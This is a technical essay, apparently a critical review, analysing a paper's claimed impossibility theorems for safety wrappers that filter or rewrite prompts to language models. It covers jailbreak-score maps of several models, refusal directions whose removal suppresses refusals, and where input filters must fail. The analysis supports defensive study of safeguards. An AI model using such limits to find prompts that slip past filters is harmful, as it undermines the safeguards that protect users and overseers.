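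A natural attempt at a safe wrapper pushes each unsafe prompt straight outwards until it is 0.5 from the origin. This works everywhere except at the origin, which has no outward direction. A prompt just to its left goes to (−0.5, 0) and one just to its right goes to (0.5, 0), so the wrapper jumps there. To make it continuous, the designer can stretch the disc of radius 0.01 around the origin over the entire unsafe disc. Only prompts in that small disc, which has 1/2,500 of the unsafe disc's area, then produce unsafe outputs. As on the line, the designer can make failures rarer but cannot reduce the severity of the worst one.

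The argument extends to unsafe pockets of any shape. Suppose X is Euclidean space of any dimension, and the pocket is a bounded open set of unsafe prompts with safe prompts arbitrarily close to every point of its edge. By boundary fixation, D leaves the edge unchanged. Define a new map that agrees with D inside the pocket and leaves every other point unchanged. This map is continuous because both parts leave the edge unchanged.

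Some ball contains both the pocket and everything D produces from it. The new map sends this ball into itself and leaves every point on its surface unchanged, so by the argument above, which works in any number of dimensions, its outputs cover the ball. Prompts outside the pocket stay outside it, so every output inside the pocket must come from a prompt inside it. D's outputs from the pocket therefore cover the whole pocket, including its worst prompt.

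In the convex example, by contrast, the unsafe region extends outwards without limit, so the wrapper can pull it in towards the disc from one side. On the original line, the unsafe region runs up to the end of the space at 1, so the wrapper can fold it back. The wrapper can do neither with an enclosed pocket, because safe prompts surround it.

Dimension also affects what counts as enclosed. In three dimensions, only a complete shell of safe prompts encloses an unsafe ball at its centre. A ring does not, because a sheet attached to the ring can bulge over the ball. But the ring would still be a problem if the unsafe region were an endless column through its middle, since every sheet attached to the ring would have to cross the column. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a related test to help judge whether a continuous control policy is feasible. The test is whether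 a loop of states can shrink to a point without leaving the permitted states.

### An earlier result about defences for classifiers

The idea that a defence must match the topology of its data is older than the trilemma. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, studied defences against inputs that an attacker has slightly altered to make a classifier fail. These defences assume that natural data lie on a manifold, a smooth shape with fewer dimensions than the space around it. They move each input to the nearest point on the manifold before classifying it. Since nobody knows the true manifold, they approximate it with a generative model, which turns random noise into realistic data.

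Suppose the data form several separate pieces, one for each class, and the noise forms fewer clusters than that. Jang and colleagues proved that a continuous generative model must then produce some points that the real data would be unlikely to contain. As in the two-piece example, this is because a continuous map keeps a connected set connected, so a cluster of noise that maps to two pieces of data must also map to points between them. The defence can then "repair" an input by moving it into the gap between pieces.

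Their theorem is about the generative model, not the map that moves inputs, and it does not require the defence to be continuous or to leave good inputs unchanged. It is therefore not an early version of the trilemma, though both results rely on comparing the shape of a map's outputs with the shape of its target.

Jang and colleagues tested the idea on three artificial datasets in the plane. They moved points a distance of 0.2 off the manifold and measured how far the defence's answer was from the original point. Telling the generative model how many classes there were reduced the average error considerably:

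| Dataset | Error without class information | Error with class information |
|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking half-circles | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Three spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Two concentric circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Part of this improvement came from better starting points for the search, so the table does not isolate the effect of topology. Having the correct number of noise clusters was not always enough. When the researchers placed two clusters side by side instead of one above the other, the model joined the half-circles again. With the concentric circles, a model produced the right number of pieces but no closed loops, which is the same difficulty as in the ring example.

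The improved defence searches each piece separately and then chooses the nearest result. That choice can jump from one piece to another as the input changes, so the defence loses continuity where the two-piece argument requires it.

### What is known about real safe regions

The most direct evidence comes from Munshi and colleagues' maps of three models. They placed prompts on a 25 by 25 grid according to two features of how a prompt frames its request. Two other models judged each response for ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the prompt's score, from 0 to 1. An automated search used up to 15,000 queries per model to look for the highest-scoring prompt in each cell.

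| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Cells above 0.5 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | A high plateau with a few narrow channels of lower scores |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | Safe and unsafe cells mixed together |
| GPT-5-Mini | about 452 | 0 | Nothing above 0.5 |

If these maps showed the true score of every prompt, a wrapper would face serious limits on the first two models. On the Llama map, a plateau close to 1 would separate the safe channels, so the path bound would also be close to 1. The GPT-OSS map would probably contain both separate safe islands and enclosed unsafe pockets.

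But the maps cannot support that conclusion, mainly because each cell records only the worst prompt that the search found. An unsafe cell may also contain many safe prompts, and these may connect safe areas that look separate. Many cells are empty, including almost two-thirds of those for GPT-OSS-20B. Munshi and colleagues also acknowledge that two features cannot capture every way prompts differ, so areas that look separate on the map may be connected through another dimension. They ran shorter searches on five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but filled less than 30% of the grid on average, which is too little to reveal pieces or holes.

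Bhatt and colleagues made a similar map of GPT-3.5 Turbo and simulated a wrapper that moves each unsafe cell towards a nearby safe one. Without the wrapper, 66 of the 82 filled cells scored above 0.5, and none did when the wrapper could move cells up to eight steps. This is consistent with the arguments above, because the simulated wrapper can send neighbouring cells to different safe areas and so is not continuous. The simulation also moved points on a recorded map, whereas a real wrapper has to rewrite text.

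Research on how models refuse requests gives a simpler picture, though only indirectly. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, controls refusal. Removing that direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it causes refusals of harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found cones of such directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses such a cone as a reference to check whether further training changes a model's refusal geometry, which may therefore change over the model's lifetime.

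The safe region differs from a cone of directions that control refusal, because a model also behaves safely when it answers a harmless question. *Minionese* also reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) could separate a model's internal representation of harmfulness from its tendency to refuse. In an idealised example, suppose each is a single coordinate, h for harmfulness and r for refusal, and a prompt is unsafe when h is above 0.5 and r is below 0.5. The unsafe region is then one quarter of the plane, and the other three quarters form an L-shaped safe region.

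The L shape is not convex, but a suitable wrapper still exists. One such wrapper replaces each unsafe prompt (h, r) with (h − k, r + k), where k is the smaller of h − 0.5 and 0.5 − r. For example, (0.9, 0.3) has k = 0.2 and becomes (0.7, 0.5), which is on the boundary. This wrapper is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is complete up to the threshold.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and nobody has shown that two of them determine whether a response is safe. An input wrapper can change activations only by changing the text, and there may be no text that produces the activations it needs.

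## Whether text prompts form a continuous space

The examples so far put prompts on a line or in a plane, where one prompt can change gradually into another. A text prompt, however, is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no prompt lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Boundary fixation assumes a connected space, so it may not apply to text.

### Prompts as strings of tokens

One natural distance between two prompts is the number of single-token edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one into the other. Different prompts are then at least 1 apart, so the only prompt within 0.5 of a given prompt is that prompt itself. Every set of prompts is therefore open, which means the space has the discrete topology. The space is disconnected because it can be split into two nonempty open sets that don't overlap. Every wrapper on it is also continuous, because continuity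 at a prompt only restricts the wrapper's outputs for prompts arbitrarily close to it, and there are no others that close.

Bhatt and colleagues give the smallest example in an appendix, to show that the result can fail when the space is not connected. The space has two prompts, 0 and 1, with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and τ = 0.5, and the wrapper sends both prompts to 0. The wrapper leaves the only safe prompt unchanged, and both outputs score 0, which is below τ. It is also continuous, because every function on this space is, so it meets all three demands.

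The same wrapper works on text of any length. It leaves every safe prompt unchanged and sends all the others to one safe prompt, such as "Hello". In the discrete topology, it is continuous, utility-preserving and complete. Topology therefore doesn't rule it out, though building it would be very hard because it requires knowing exactly which prompts are safe.

Choosing another notion of closeness does not help. The following derivation shows that no topology on text prompts satisfies the theorem's premises:

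1. All finite strings of tokens can go in a single list, with shorter strings first. Their scores then form a list too.
2. Take a safe prompt that scores 0.3 and an unsafe one that scores 0.76. No list contains every number between 0.3 and 0.76, so there is some number c in that range that no prompt scores.
3. The prompts that score below c and those that score above c are two non-empty sets with nothing in common, and together they make up the whole space.
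4. If f is continuous, both sets are open, so the space is not connected.

A connected space of text prompts would therefore need a score that is discontinuous or that never crosses the threshold.

The project's website covers this less carefully than the paper's appendix. Its page on the theorem's scope, *Limitations & Counter-examples*, lists connectedness as a necessary premise but does not mention text among the cases the theorem does not cover. On another page, *Formal Framework*, the authors support the continuity assumption by citing systems whose tokenizer "varies continuously on edits of the input". A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, outputs whole-number labels. It is continuous only in the sense that every function on a discrete space is, and changing one letter can alter how it splits a whole word.

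### Extending observed scores to a connected space

Bhatt and colleagues give two replies to the objection. The first, Theorem 8.1, uses the Tietze extension theorem. Under that theorem, a continuous numerical function on a closed subset of a metric space extends continuously to the whole space. Let X be a connected metric space that contains a finite set S of prompts with known scores, at least one below τ and at least one above it. Because S is finite, it is closed and any function on it is continuous. Tietze's theorem therefore gives a continuous score f on all of X that agrees with the known scores. Since f takes values on both sides of τ, boundary fixation applies to it.

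The website's page *From Discrete to Continuous* has an example with four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, with τ = 0.5. The page doesn't give the prompts positions, but if we place them at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and join their scores with straight segments, the extended score reaches 0.5 at about 2.43. Any continuous wrapper on the whole line that leaves every safe position unchanged must leave that point unchanged too.

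But the only real prompts are the four at whole numbers, so nobody can type prompt 2.43. The position of the failing point also depends on how the scores are joined. If the extended score stays at 0.30 until 2.9 and then climbs to 0.76 at 3, the failing point moves to about 2.94. *Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)* describes the impossibility as a property of the data, whatever the method of interpolation. Every continuous extension does have a failing point, but it lies between the prompts, at a point the data do not supply. The Lean statement on the same page assumes that X is connected and that the wrapper is continuous on all of it, as does the Lean statement for boundary fixation.

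The reply also requires a filter on the larger space, but Tietze's theorem, as used here, extends only the score. Suppose the real filter leaves prompts 1 and 2 unchanged and sends 3 and 4 to 1. One continuous extension of this filter to the line leaves every position up to 2.43 unchanged, then falls steadily to 1 at position 3 and stays there. It agrees with the real filter on all four prompts and preserves the enlarged safe region. It fails only at 2.43, which is not a prompt, so the theorem is correct about the extended filter and the real filter is still complete.

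The same construction works in Euclidean space of any dimension. Let S be the finite set of prompts that fit in the model's context window (the longest input it can read), and suppose none of them scores exactly τ. The extended wrapper must leave the closure of the enlarged safe region unchanged and agree with the real filter on every unsafe prompt in S. These two sets are closed and do not overlap, so the requirements define a continuous function on their union, which is also closed. Tietze's theorem extends this function to the whole space, one coordinate at a time. Boundary fixation then gives a failing point z that scores exactly τ, so z is not a prompt anyone could type.

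Rounded scores can complicate this, because a real prompt may then score exactly τ. If the chosen extension has safe points arbitrarily close to that prompt, the extended wrapper must leave it unchanged, although the filter on text still need not.

The more severe failures in the previous section can also fall between real prompts. In the example with two separate safe regions, the score rose from 0 at each end of the line to 1 in the middle, and τ was 0.6. If the only real prompts are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, only the one at 0.5 is unsafe, and a filter can send it to 0.25. Any continuous extension of this filter must output the unsafe point 0.5 for some input between 0.5 and 0.75, but no real prompt lies there.

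One confirmed safe prompt and one confirmed unsafe prompt for a model make the impossibility apply only to defences that act on a connected space and preserve every safe point in it, including points that correspond to no text. *From Discrete to Continuous* argues that two such prompts make it apply to every continuous defence on that model. "Your benchmark is enough" is too strong a claim because it leaves out those conditions.

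### Prompts one edit apart

The second reply avoids topology and begins with a discrete version of the intermediate value theorem (Theorem 8.2 in the paper). If a chain of prompts is numbered 0 to n + 1, and prompt 0 scores below τ while prompt n + 1 scores at least τ, then some prompt i scores below τ and prompt i + 1 scores at least τ. The last prompt in the chain that scores below τ can serve as prompt i. It cannot be the final prompt, so another prompt follows it, and that prompt scores at least τ.

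For text, each step in the chain can be a single-token edit. Such edits can turn any prompt into any other, so every route from a safe prompt to an unsafe one includes an edit that raises the score from below τ to τ or higher. For example, if τ = 0.5 and the scores along one route are 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.41, 0.83 and 0.95, that edit raises the score from 0.41 to 0.83. Unlike in the continuous case, no prompt has to score exactly 0.5, and the jump can be large.

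A complete filter can handle this crossing without treating the two neighbours very differently. If the prompts are numbered from 0 to 5, the filter can leave the safe ones, 0 to 3, unchanged and send the unsafe ones, 4 and 5, to 3. Neighbouring inputs then have outputs that are the same or one edit apart, and the highest output score is 0.41. This works because a finite chain, unlike the continuous line, has a last safe prompt where the filter can send the unsafe ones.

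Separate safe regions can still make a filter fail seriously on text. Suppose five prompts in a chain score 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the filter must map neighbouring prompts to outputs at most one step apart. The two end prompts are safe, so the filter must leave them unchanged. Its outputs must then get from the first prompt to the last in four moves of at most one step each, so the filter cannot change any prompt, including the one that scores 0.9.

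More generally, suppose one edit to the input changes the filter's output by at most one edit. Because the filter leaves the safe prompts a and b unchanged, its outputs along any chain from a to b also contain a chain from a to b. Each such chain has a highest score, and the worst output must score at least as high as the lowest of these peaks. This is the path bound from the previous section, with edits in place of continuous movement, and a user can type the prompts that produce the failing outputs.

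This argument applies only if the designer requires that one edit to the input change the output by at most one edit. If the output may change by up to four edits, the filter in the example can send the first three prompts to the first and the last two to the last, so every output is safe. Designers have little reason to impose the stricter limit, since a single added word can justify rewriting a whole sentence. No one has shown, either, that the safe prompts of a real model fall into regions that single-token edits cannot connect.

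### Why a complete filter must merge prompts

The main discrete result, Theorem 8.3, concerns injectivity. A wrapper is injective if different prompts always give different outputs. Let D be a utility-preserving wrapper on a finite set that contains both safe and unsafe prompts. The theorem has two halves:

- If D is injective, every prompt that scores τ or higher still scores τ or higher after wrapping, so D is incomplete.
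- If D is complete, it sends at least two different prompts to the same output.

For the first half, suppose u scores at least τ but D(u) is safe. D leaves safe prompts unchanged, so D(D(u)) = D(u). Since D is injective, it follows that D(u) = u. This is a contradiction, because D(u) is safe and u is not.

For the second half, take any unsafe prompt u. Completeness makes D(u) safe, so utility preservation again gives D(D(u)) = D(u). The prompts u and D(u) differ, because one is unsafe and the other is safe, but D maps both to D(u).

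Neither half uses the assumption that the set is finite. When it is finite, the result also follows from counting. Each safe prompt is already its own output, so an injective wrapper has no safe outputs left for the unsafe prompts. With the four prompts above, an injective wrapper can only leave the prompts scoring 0.76 and 0.95 unchanged or swap them, and either way both outputs are still unsafe. A complete wrapper might send both to the prompt that scores 0.12, which would then be the output for three different inputs.

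Bhatt and colleagues describe this merging as how a complete filter works, not as a failure. If the filter turns an attack into a harmless prompt, the model receives the same input as if a user had typed the harmless prompt. Any system that detects or records attacks must therefore examine the text before the filter changes it.

For a developer this is a mild restriction. The application can log every original prompt, and the user who typed the harmless prompt loses nothing. (A later section covers what real rewriting systems do to harmless prompts.) Few developers would ask for an injective filter anyway. *Discrete Impossibility*, the website's page on these results, adds that a wrapper with fewer possible outputs than there are attacks must merge some of the attacks. Merging attacks is also harmless, since a filter can do it by replacing every attack with "Hello".

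The discrete theorem therefore does not extend the trilemma to text. *From Discrete to Continuous* states that the two arguments reach the same conclusion, and the code repository, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, extends the main result to "discrete token spaces". But no continuous wrapper on a connected space is both utility-preserving and complete, while such wrappers do exist on a discrete space. They only have to send some different prompts to the same output, as the two-prompt wrapper at the start of this section does when it sends both 0 and 1 to 0.

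### Images, audio and embedding vectors

The theorem fits images and sound much better than it fits text. An image made of n brightness values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a sound recording is a similar list of pressure values. Such a cube is connected, so if the model's score is continuous and takes values on both sides of τ, the trilemma applies to any wrapper that acts on the whole cube.

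Stored images are not perfectly continuous either. A common format allows 256 levels for each value, so there are finitely many images of a given size, and strictly speaking the argument about listing prompts rules them out too. But the steps between images are much smaller than those between text prompts. Rounding the failing point z to the nearest stored image changes each value by at most 1/510, or about 0.002. Someone could submit that image, and if neither the score nor the wrapper is very steep, its output would score very close to τ. With text, the nearest real prompt to z may behave quite differently from z.

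Inside a language model, the first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of continuous values that the rest of the model processes. If the prompt length is fixed, all possible lists of embeddings form a Euclidean space, which is connected. The theorem therefore covers a wrapper that acts on embeddings with a continuous score. But prompts of different lengths belong to spaces of different dimensions, so the combined space is disconnected unless the developer pads every prompt to one length or finds another way to join the spaces.

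The theorem also requires this wrapper to leave safe vectors unchanged even when they match no token. This might matter to someone who can feed vectors directly into a model, but a designer can drop the requirement without affecting users who can only type text.

### How continuous language models are

Even if text is discrete, language models might behave continuously on embeddings. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested this on six models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They replaced one token's embedding with a mixture of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas" and asked whether the result was red. As the mixture changed, Llama 3's output moved smoothly between "yes" and "no", though it classified every mixture as a fruit.

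When the researchers asked for the fruit's most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models answered "red" and "yellow" at the two ends but "green" for mixtures in the middle. So a model's behaviour between two real prompts can differ from its behaviour at both of them. An extension chosen for mathematical convenience in the Tietze argument may therefore not match the model's actual behaviour between prompts.

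Marro and colleagues also measured how sharply the answers changed, using 50 pairs of objects, four questions per pair and 40 steps from one object to the other. The answers from Llama 2 and Gemma 2 changed more sharply, relative to their overall change, than those from the other models. The researchers asked only about everyday objects and did not measure harmful behaviour.

Another experiment varied a token's "duration", which is normally 1 and determines how much weight the model's attention mechanism gives the token. When a sentence contained four copies of "apple", reducing their duration made Llama 3 count four, then three, two and one. Across 200 counting tasks, the six models gave on average 2.9 times as many distinct answers as they would have if duration had no effect. This ratio averaged 3.6 for Llama 2 and 1.85 for Mistral. A token gradually loses its influence as its duration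 shrinks towards zero, so duration could in principle join prompts of different lengths into one connected space.

The deviation score f can be discontinuous even when the model's probabilities are continuous. If f is the score of the model's most likely response, it can jump when another response becomes the most likely. If f is instead the average score of responses sampled from the model, and response length is limited, then f is a finite sum of each response's score times its probability. Each probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so if those vary continuously with the embeddings, f does too.

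Averaging also suits models that choose their responses at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a model's refusals can vary with the random seed and the temperature, which sets how much randomness the model uses. If compliance scores 1 and refusal scores 0, a model that refuses a harmful request in 60% of runs and complies in the rest has an average score of 0.4. Bhatt and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their result on random wrappers. But variation between runs of the same prompt is not evidence of a discontinuity, which would require the average to change suddenly between neighbouring prompts.

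*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of continuity for the tokens themselves. The distance between two prompts of equal length is the fraction of positions at which they differ. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that changing at most that fraction of the tokens, while keeping the last token the same, changes each next-token probability by at most ε. δ depends on the model and on ε but not on the prompt's length. The theorem covers models with bounded positional encodings (the numbers that represent each token's position), including models that use the standard rotary method.

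In a short prompt, one token may be more than the fraction δ of the prompt, and then the theorem doesn't limit the effect of replacing it. For a longer prompt, suppose that δ is 0.001 when ε is 0.01. Replacing any one token except the last in a 1,000-token prompt then changes each next-token probability by at most 0.01. If a prompt's score depended smoothly on those probabilities alone, the score would rise in small steps along a chain of such replacements from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The chain would include a safe prompt with a score just below τ, which a utility-preserving filter must leave unchanged. A complete filter could still exist, but with almost no safety margin. However, real scores depend on the whole response, and small differences can grow as the model writes.

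Pasten and colleagues tested their result with a string of 190 zeros, using 100 altered copies for each number of digits changed. Changing one digit did not alter the next token in any model. Changing nine digits altered it in only a few models. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect.

In a more practical test, the researchers used 100 pairs of Python functions that differed in one token, with a syntax error in one version of each pair. They asked five models whether the code would compile, so the answer should have changed every time. It changed in 21% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in none for phi-4. Larger Gemma 3 models were more sensitive than smaller ones. A filter built from such a model could likewise miss a single dangerous token in a long text, although the experiment did not involve filters. But one token did sometimes reverse an answer, so the steps between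 neighbouring prompts are not always small at practical lengths.

A continuous function can also change very steeply, and the arrangement of real tokens may make steep changes more likely. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the tokens of four open models could be samples from a smooth shape with limited curvature and the same dimension everywhere. On such a shape, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token should grow roughly as a fixed power of r, equal to the dimension. They found significant changes in that power, at the 0.001 level, and so rejected the smooth shape for GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. They also rejected a looser hypothesis, which lets the power fall as r grows, for all but Pythia6.9B.

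They predict that prompts containing tokens from irregular parts of the space will produce less stable responses. Boundary fixation would still hold, because a connected Hausdorff space can have corners and a dimension that varies from place to place. But steep or irregular scores make it harder to infer a model's behaviour at one prompt from its behaviour at a nearby one.

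## How far the failure spreads, and how this was tested

Boundary fixation guarantees only one unchanged prompt, z, with a score of exactly τ. Bhatt and colleagues add two results about prompts near z. One limits how far below the threshold a wrapper can push their scores, and the other gives a condition under which a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. Both results need a distance between prompts and a limit on steepness, so they suit images and embeddings better than text.

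A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. The score f is L-Lipschitz if the scores of any two prompts differ by at most L times the distance between them. With L = 5, two prompts 0.01 apart differ in score by at most 0.05. A wrapper D is K-Lipschitz if the distance between its outputs for any two prompts is at most K times the distance between the prompts. A utility-preserving wrapper doesn't change safe prompts, so the distances between them stay the same and K must be at least 1.

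### How far outputs near the boundary can fall

Theorem 5.1 keeps the assumptions of boundary fixation and adds that f is L-Lipschitz and D is K-Lipschitz. Then, for every prompt x,

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK·dist(x, z).

The proof has two steps:

1. Since D(z) = z, the distance from D(x) to z is also the distance from D(x) to D(z), which is at most K·dist(x, z).
2. Since f(z) = τ, the score of D(x) differs from τ by at most L times that distance, or LK·dist(x, z).

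The steep wrapper on the line shows that the limit can be reached. Its output falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 as the prompt rises from 0.5 to 0.55, with L = 1 and K = 10. The prompt 0.52 is 0.02 away from z = 0.5, so its output must score at least 0.5 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.3. The wrapper's output is exactly 0.3.

This limits how far below 0.5 an output can fall, but the output can still be safe. The steep wrapper obeys the theorem and still makes every prompt except 0.5 strictly safe. According to the website's page *Limitations & Counter-examples*, the theorem does not rule out a small reduction. A designer can use the theorem to work out how steep the wrapper must be. For the prompt 0.51 to come out at 0.3 or lower, K must be at least 20.

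Step 2 also gives an upper limit of τ + LK·dist(x, z) on the score, so outputs for prompts very close to z cannot score far above the threshold.

### The band just below the threshold

Theorem 5.2 states that the band of prompts scoring between τ − ε and τ has positive measure, meaning its length, area or volume is greater than zero. The theorem assumes that some prompt scores below τ − ε. Because the space is connected, some prompt c then scores exactly τ − ε/2. Every prompt within ε/(4L) of c scores within ε/4 of that value, so the band contains a ball around c.

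This argument does not depend on the wrapper, because the definition of the band uses only the score. On the line with ε = 0.1, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.5, and every prompt in it except 0.5 is safe. The wrapper leaves these safe prompts unchanged, as utility preservation requires, so the band is not a region where the wrapper has failed.

Bhatt and colleagues make the same point in a remark, adding that the set of prompts scoring exactly τ has measure zero when f is Lipschitz on Euclidean space. That is true for almost every threshold, but not all. Suppose the score rises to 0.5 at position 0.5, stays at 0.5 until position 0.7, and then rises again. With τ = 0.5, the prompts exactly at the threshold fill an interval of length 0.2. A slightly different threshold avoids the problem.

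The ball's volume gives a lower bound on the band's volume (Theorem 7.1). In n dimensions, this bound is Vₙ(ε/(4L))ⁿ, where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With L = 5 and ε = 0.1, the ball's radius, ε/(4L), is 0.1/20 = 0.005.

| Dimensions | Vₙ | Minimum volume of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3.14 | 0.0000785 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 2.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The real band may be far larger than this minimum, because the proof includes only one ball. That ball could have twice the radius, since prompts within ε/(2L) of c still score between τ − ε and τ. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the minimum by 1,024, but leaves it close to zero. If the score depends on only one coordinate and rises with a slope of 5, however, the band in a ten-dimensional unit cube is a slab 0.02 thick, with a volume of 0.02. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the band's size in a space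 with many dimensions.

### When a whole region stays unsafe

Theorem 6.3 is the only one of these results that guarantees outputs strictly above the threshold. It uses another constant, ℓ, which limits how much the wrapper D changes a prompt's score per unit of distance it moves the prompt. ℓ is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds for any prompt D moves. It is never greater than L, and it is 0 if D moves nothing.

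The proof first limits how much the wrapper can lower a score:

1. By the argument above, D(x) is at most K·dist(x, z) away from z.
2. A route from x to z and on to D(x) therefore has a length of at most (K + 1)·dist(x, z), so D moves x no further than that.
3. By the definition of ℓ, D lowers the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)·dist(x, z).

Let S be the set of prompts that satisfy f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)·dist(x, z). For each of these prompts, f(x) exceeds the threshold τ by more than the wrapper D can lower it, so f(D(x)) > τ. S is open because both sides of the inequality vary continuously with x. If S contains one prompt, it also contains every prompt close enough to that one, and so has positive measure.

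*Steep Region and Cone Bound*, another page on the project's website, describes a cone with its tip at z and a slope of ℓ(K + 1). If a prompt's score lies above the cone, the wrapper cannot bring it down to the threshold.

Suppose f has a well-defined slope at z, and let G be the rate at which the score rises there in its steepest direction. At a short distance t in that direction, the score is about τ + Gt. If G > ℓ(K + 1), the score there is above the cone, so S is not empty.

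For example, let X be the plane, let a prompt's score be its first coordinate, and let τ = 0.5. Suppose a wrapper leaves every prompt with a score of at most 0.5 unchanged and sends every other prompt (x, y) to (x − 0.1t, y + t), where t = x − 0.5. The prompt (0.9, 0) becomes (0.86, 0.4), so it moves about 0.4 but its score falls by only 0.04. For this wrapper, ℓ is about 0.1 and K about 1.58, so ℓ(K + 1) is about 0.26. This is less than G = 1, so the theorem applies. In fact, every unsafe prompt stays unsafe, because its new score, 0.5 + 0.9t, is still above 0.5.

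### What the condition assumes about the wrapper

When ℓ = L, the theorem has no consequences, because no prompt lies above the cone. The score can't exceed τ + L·dist(x, z), since f is L-Lipschitz, and the cone's slope, L(K + 1), is at least L. On the original line, moving a prompt always changes its score by exactly the distance moved, so any wrapper that moves a prompt there has ℓ = L = 1.

This is called the isotropic case, meaning that the score is equally steep in every relevant direction. *T3 · Persistent Unsafe Region* states that ℓ is much smaller than L on anisotropic surfaces, where steepness depends on direction. But ℓ also depends on the wrapper. The score in the plane example is strongly anisotropic, since it rises along one coordinate and is flat along the other. A wrapper that moves each unsafe prompt straight back to a first coordinate of 0.5 still has ℓ = L = 1, and no output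 scores above the threshold. The sideways wrapper has an ℓ of about 0.1 on the same surface because it moves prompts in a direction that hardly lowers their scores.

So ℓ partly measures how well the wrapper works. Since K is at least 1, the condition G > ℓ(K + 1) can hold only if ℓ is less than half of G. Theorem 6.3 therefore applies only to wrappers that never lower a score even half as fast as scores rise at z. This comes close to assuming that the wrapper is weak and concluding that it leaves some prompts unsafe. Any wrapper that is complete up to the threshold has ℓ(K + 1) ≥ G, so the theorem cannot rule out such a wrapper.

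The result is more useful when something other than the designer's choice keeps ℓ low. For example, a rewriter might be allowed to rephrase a request but not to change what the user asks for. If the score depends mainly on what the user asks for, no permitted rewrite lowers it much, and the theorem identifies a region that the rewriter cannot make safe. Applying the theorem this way would require measuring ℓ over the permitted rewrites.

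Theorem 7.2 gives a minimum size for the failing region on a line. Suppose the score is at least τ + c(x − z) for every x less than δ₀ to the right of z, and c > ℓ(K + 1). Then the prompts whose outputs stay unsafe have a total length of at least δ₀. If the score has a constant slope c on both sides of z, however, the wrapper cannot move prompts close to z. Their outputs would also be close to z, so any movement would change the score at a rate of c and make ℓ at least c, which contradicts c > ℓ(K + 1). In that case, the failing region includes prompts that the wrapper leaves unchanged.

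### Choosing how steep to make a wrapper

The condition G > ℓ(K + 1) is equivalent to K < K*, where K* = G/ℓ − 1. If G = 5 and ℓ = 1, then K* = 4. A wrapper with K = 3 leaves some prompts unsafe, but the theorem does not apply to one with K = 4. With the same G and ℓ = 2.5, K* is only 1, and the theorem does not apply to any utility-preserving wrapper.

Theorem 7.3 presents this as a dilemma for the designer. A wrapper with K below K* leaves an unsafe region, but once K reaches K*, the paper claims only that the theorem no longer rules out success. The page *Defense Dilemma (K*)* goes further and argues that no value of K avoids the dilemma, because a large K widens the band of prompts that the wrapper cannot push far below τ.

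Theorem 5.1 implies the opposite. It guarantees that outputs score above τ − ε only for prompts less than ε/(LK) away from z, and this distance shrinks as K grows. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, it falls from 0.1 when K = 1 to 0.01 when K = 10. A large K therefore does not force more outputs to stay near the threshold, but neighbouring prompts may receive very different rewrites, in which case testing one reveals less about the other. The page also includes the case of a constant wrapper, with K = 0, which cannot leave two different safe prompts unchanged.

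K* is also not fixed while the designer adjusts K. A different wrapper generally has a different ℓ, which changes K* as well.

*The Engineering Prescription* suggests reducing L, partly to shrink the unsafe region. Reducing L does not necessarily shrink it, because halving every slope of the score halves both G and ℓ, so K* stays the same. A lower L does make monitoring easier, because a prompt that scores f(x) is at least |f(x) − τ|/L away from the boundary. If τ = 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.3 is at least 0.04 from the boundary when L = 5 and at least 0.2 when L = 1.

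### Wrappers followed by tools

An agent may pass a wrapper's output through several tools before it acts. The Lipschitz constants of these successive stages multiply (Theorem 9.3). If each of five stages can at most double the distance between two inputs, the five together can increase it by at most a factor of 32.

The actual increase may be smaller. One stage might double only the first coordinate of a point and the next only the second. Each stage has a constant of 2, and together they double every distance, so their combined constant is 2 rather than 4.

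Theorem 9.4 treats the wrapper and the tools as a single function P. If P is continuous and returns every safe prompt unchanged, boundary fixation applies to P as it does to a wrapper. Suppose τ = 0.5, L = 1, the wrapper has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and each of five tools has a constant of 2. For a prompt 0.01 from z, the final output can score anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82.

Bhatt and colleagues say that a longer chain widens the failure band, but the calculation shows only that the outcome is harder to predict, and the outcome could be better or worse. They ran no experiment with a pipeline. They also note that the assumption about safe prompts fails for arbitrary tools. For instance, a search tool turns a harmless query into a list of results, so the chain does not return the query unchanged.

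### The estimate for Llama-3-8B

Bhatt and colleagues argue that real models meet the condition for Theorem 6.3, starting from the maps that Munshi and colleagues made of three models. Each filled cell in a map records the worst prompt found there, and the mean score of these cells was 0.93 for Llama-3-8B, 0.73 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.47 for GPT-5-Mini. The theorem does not apply to GPT-5-Mini, whose map has no unsafe cells.

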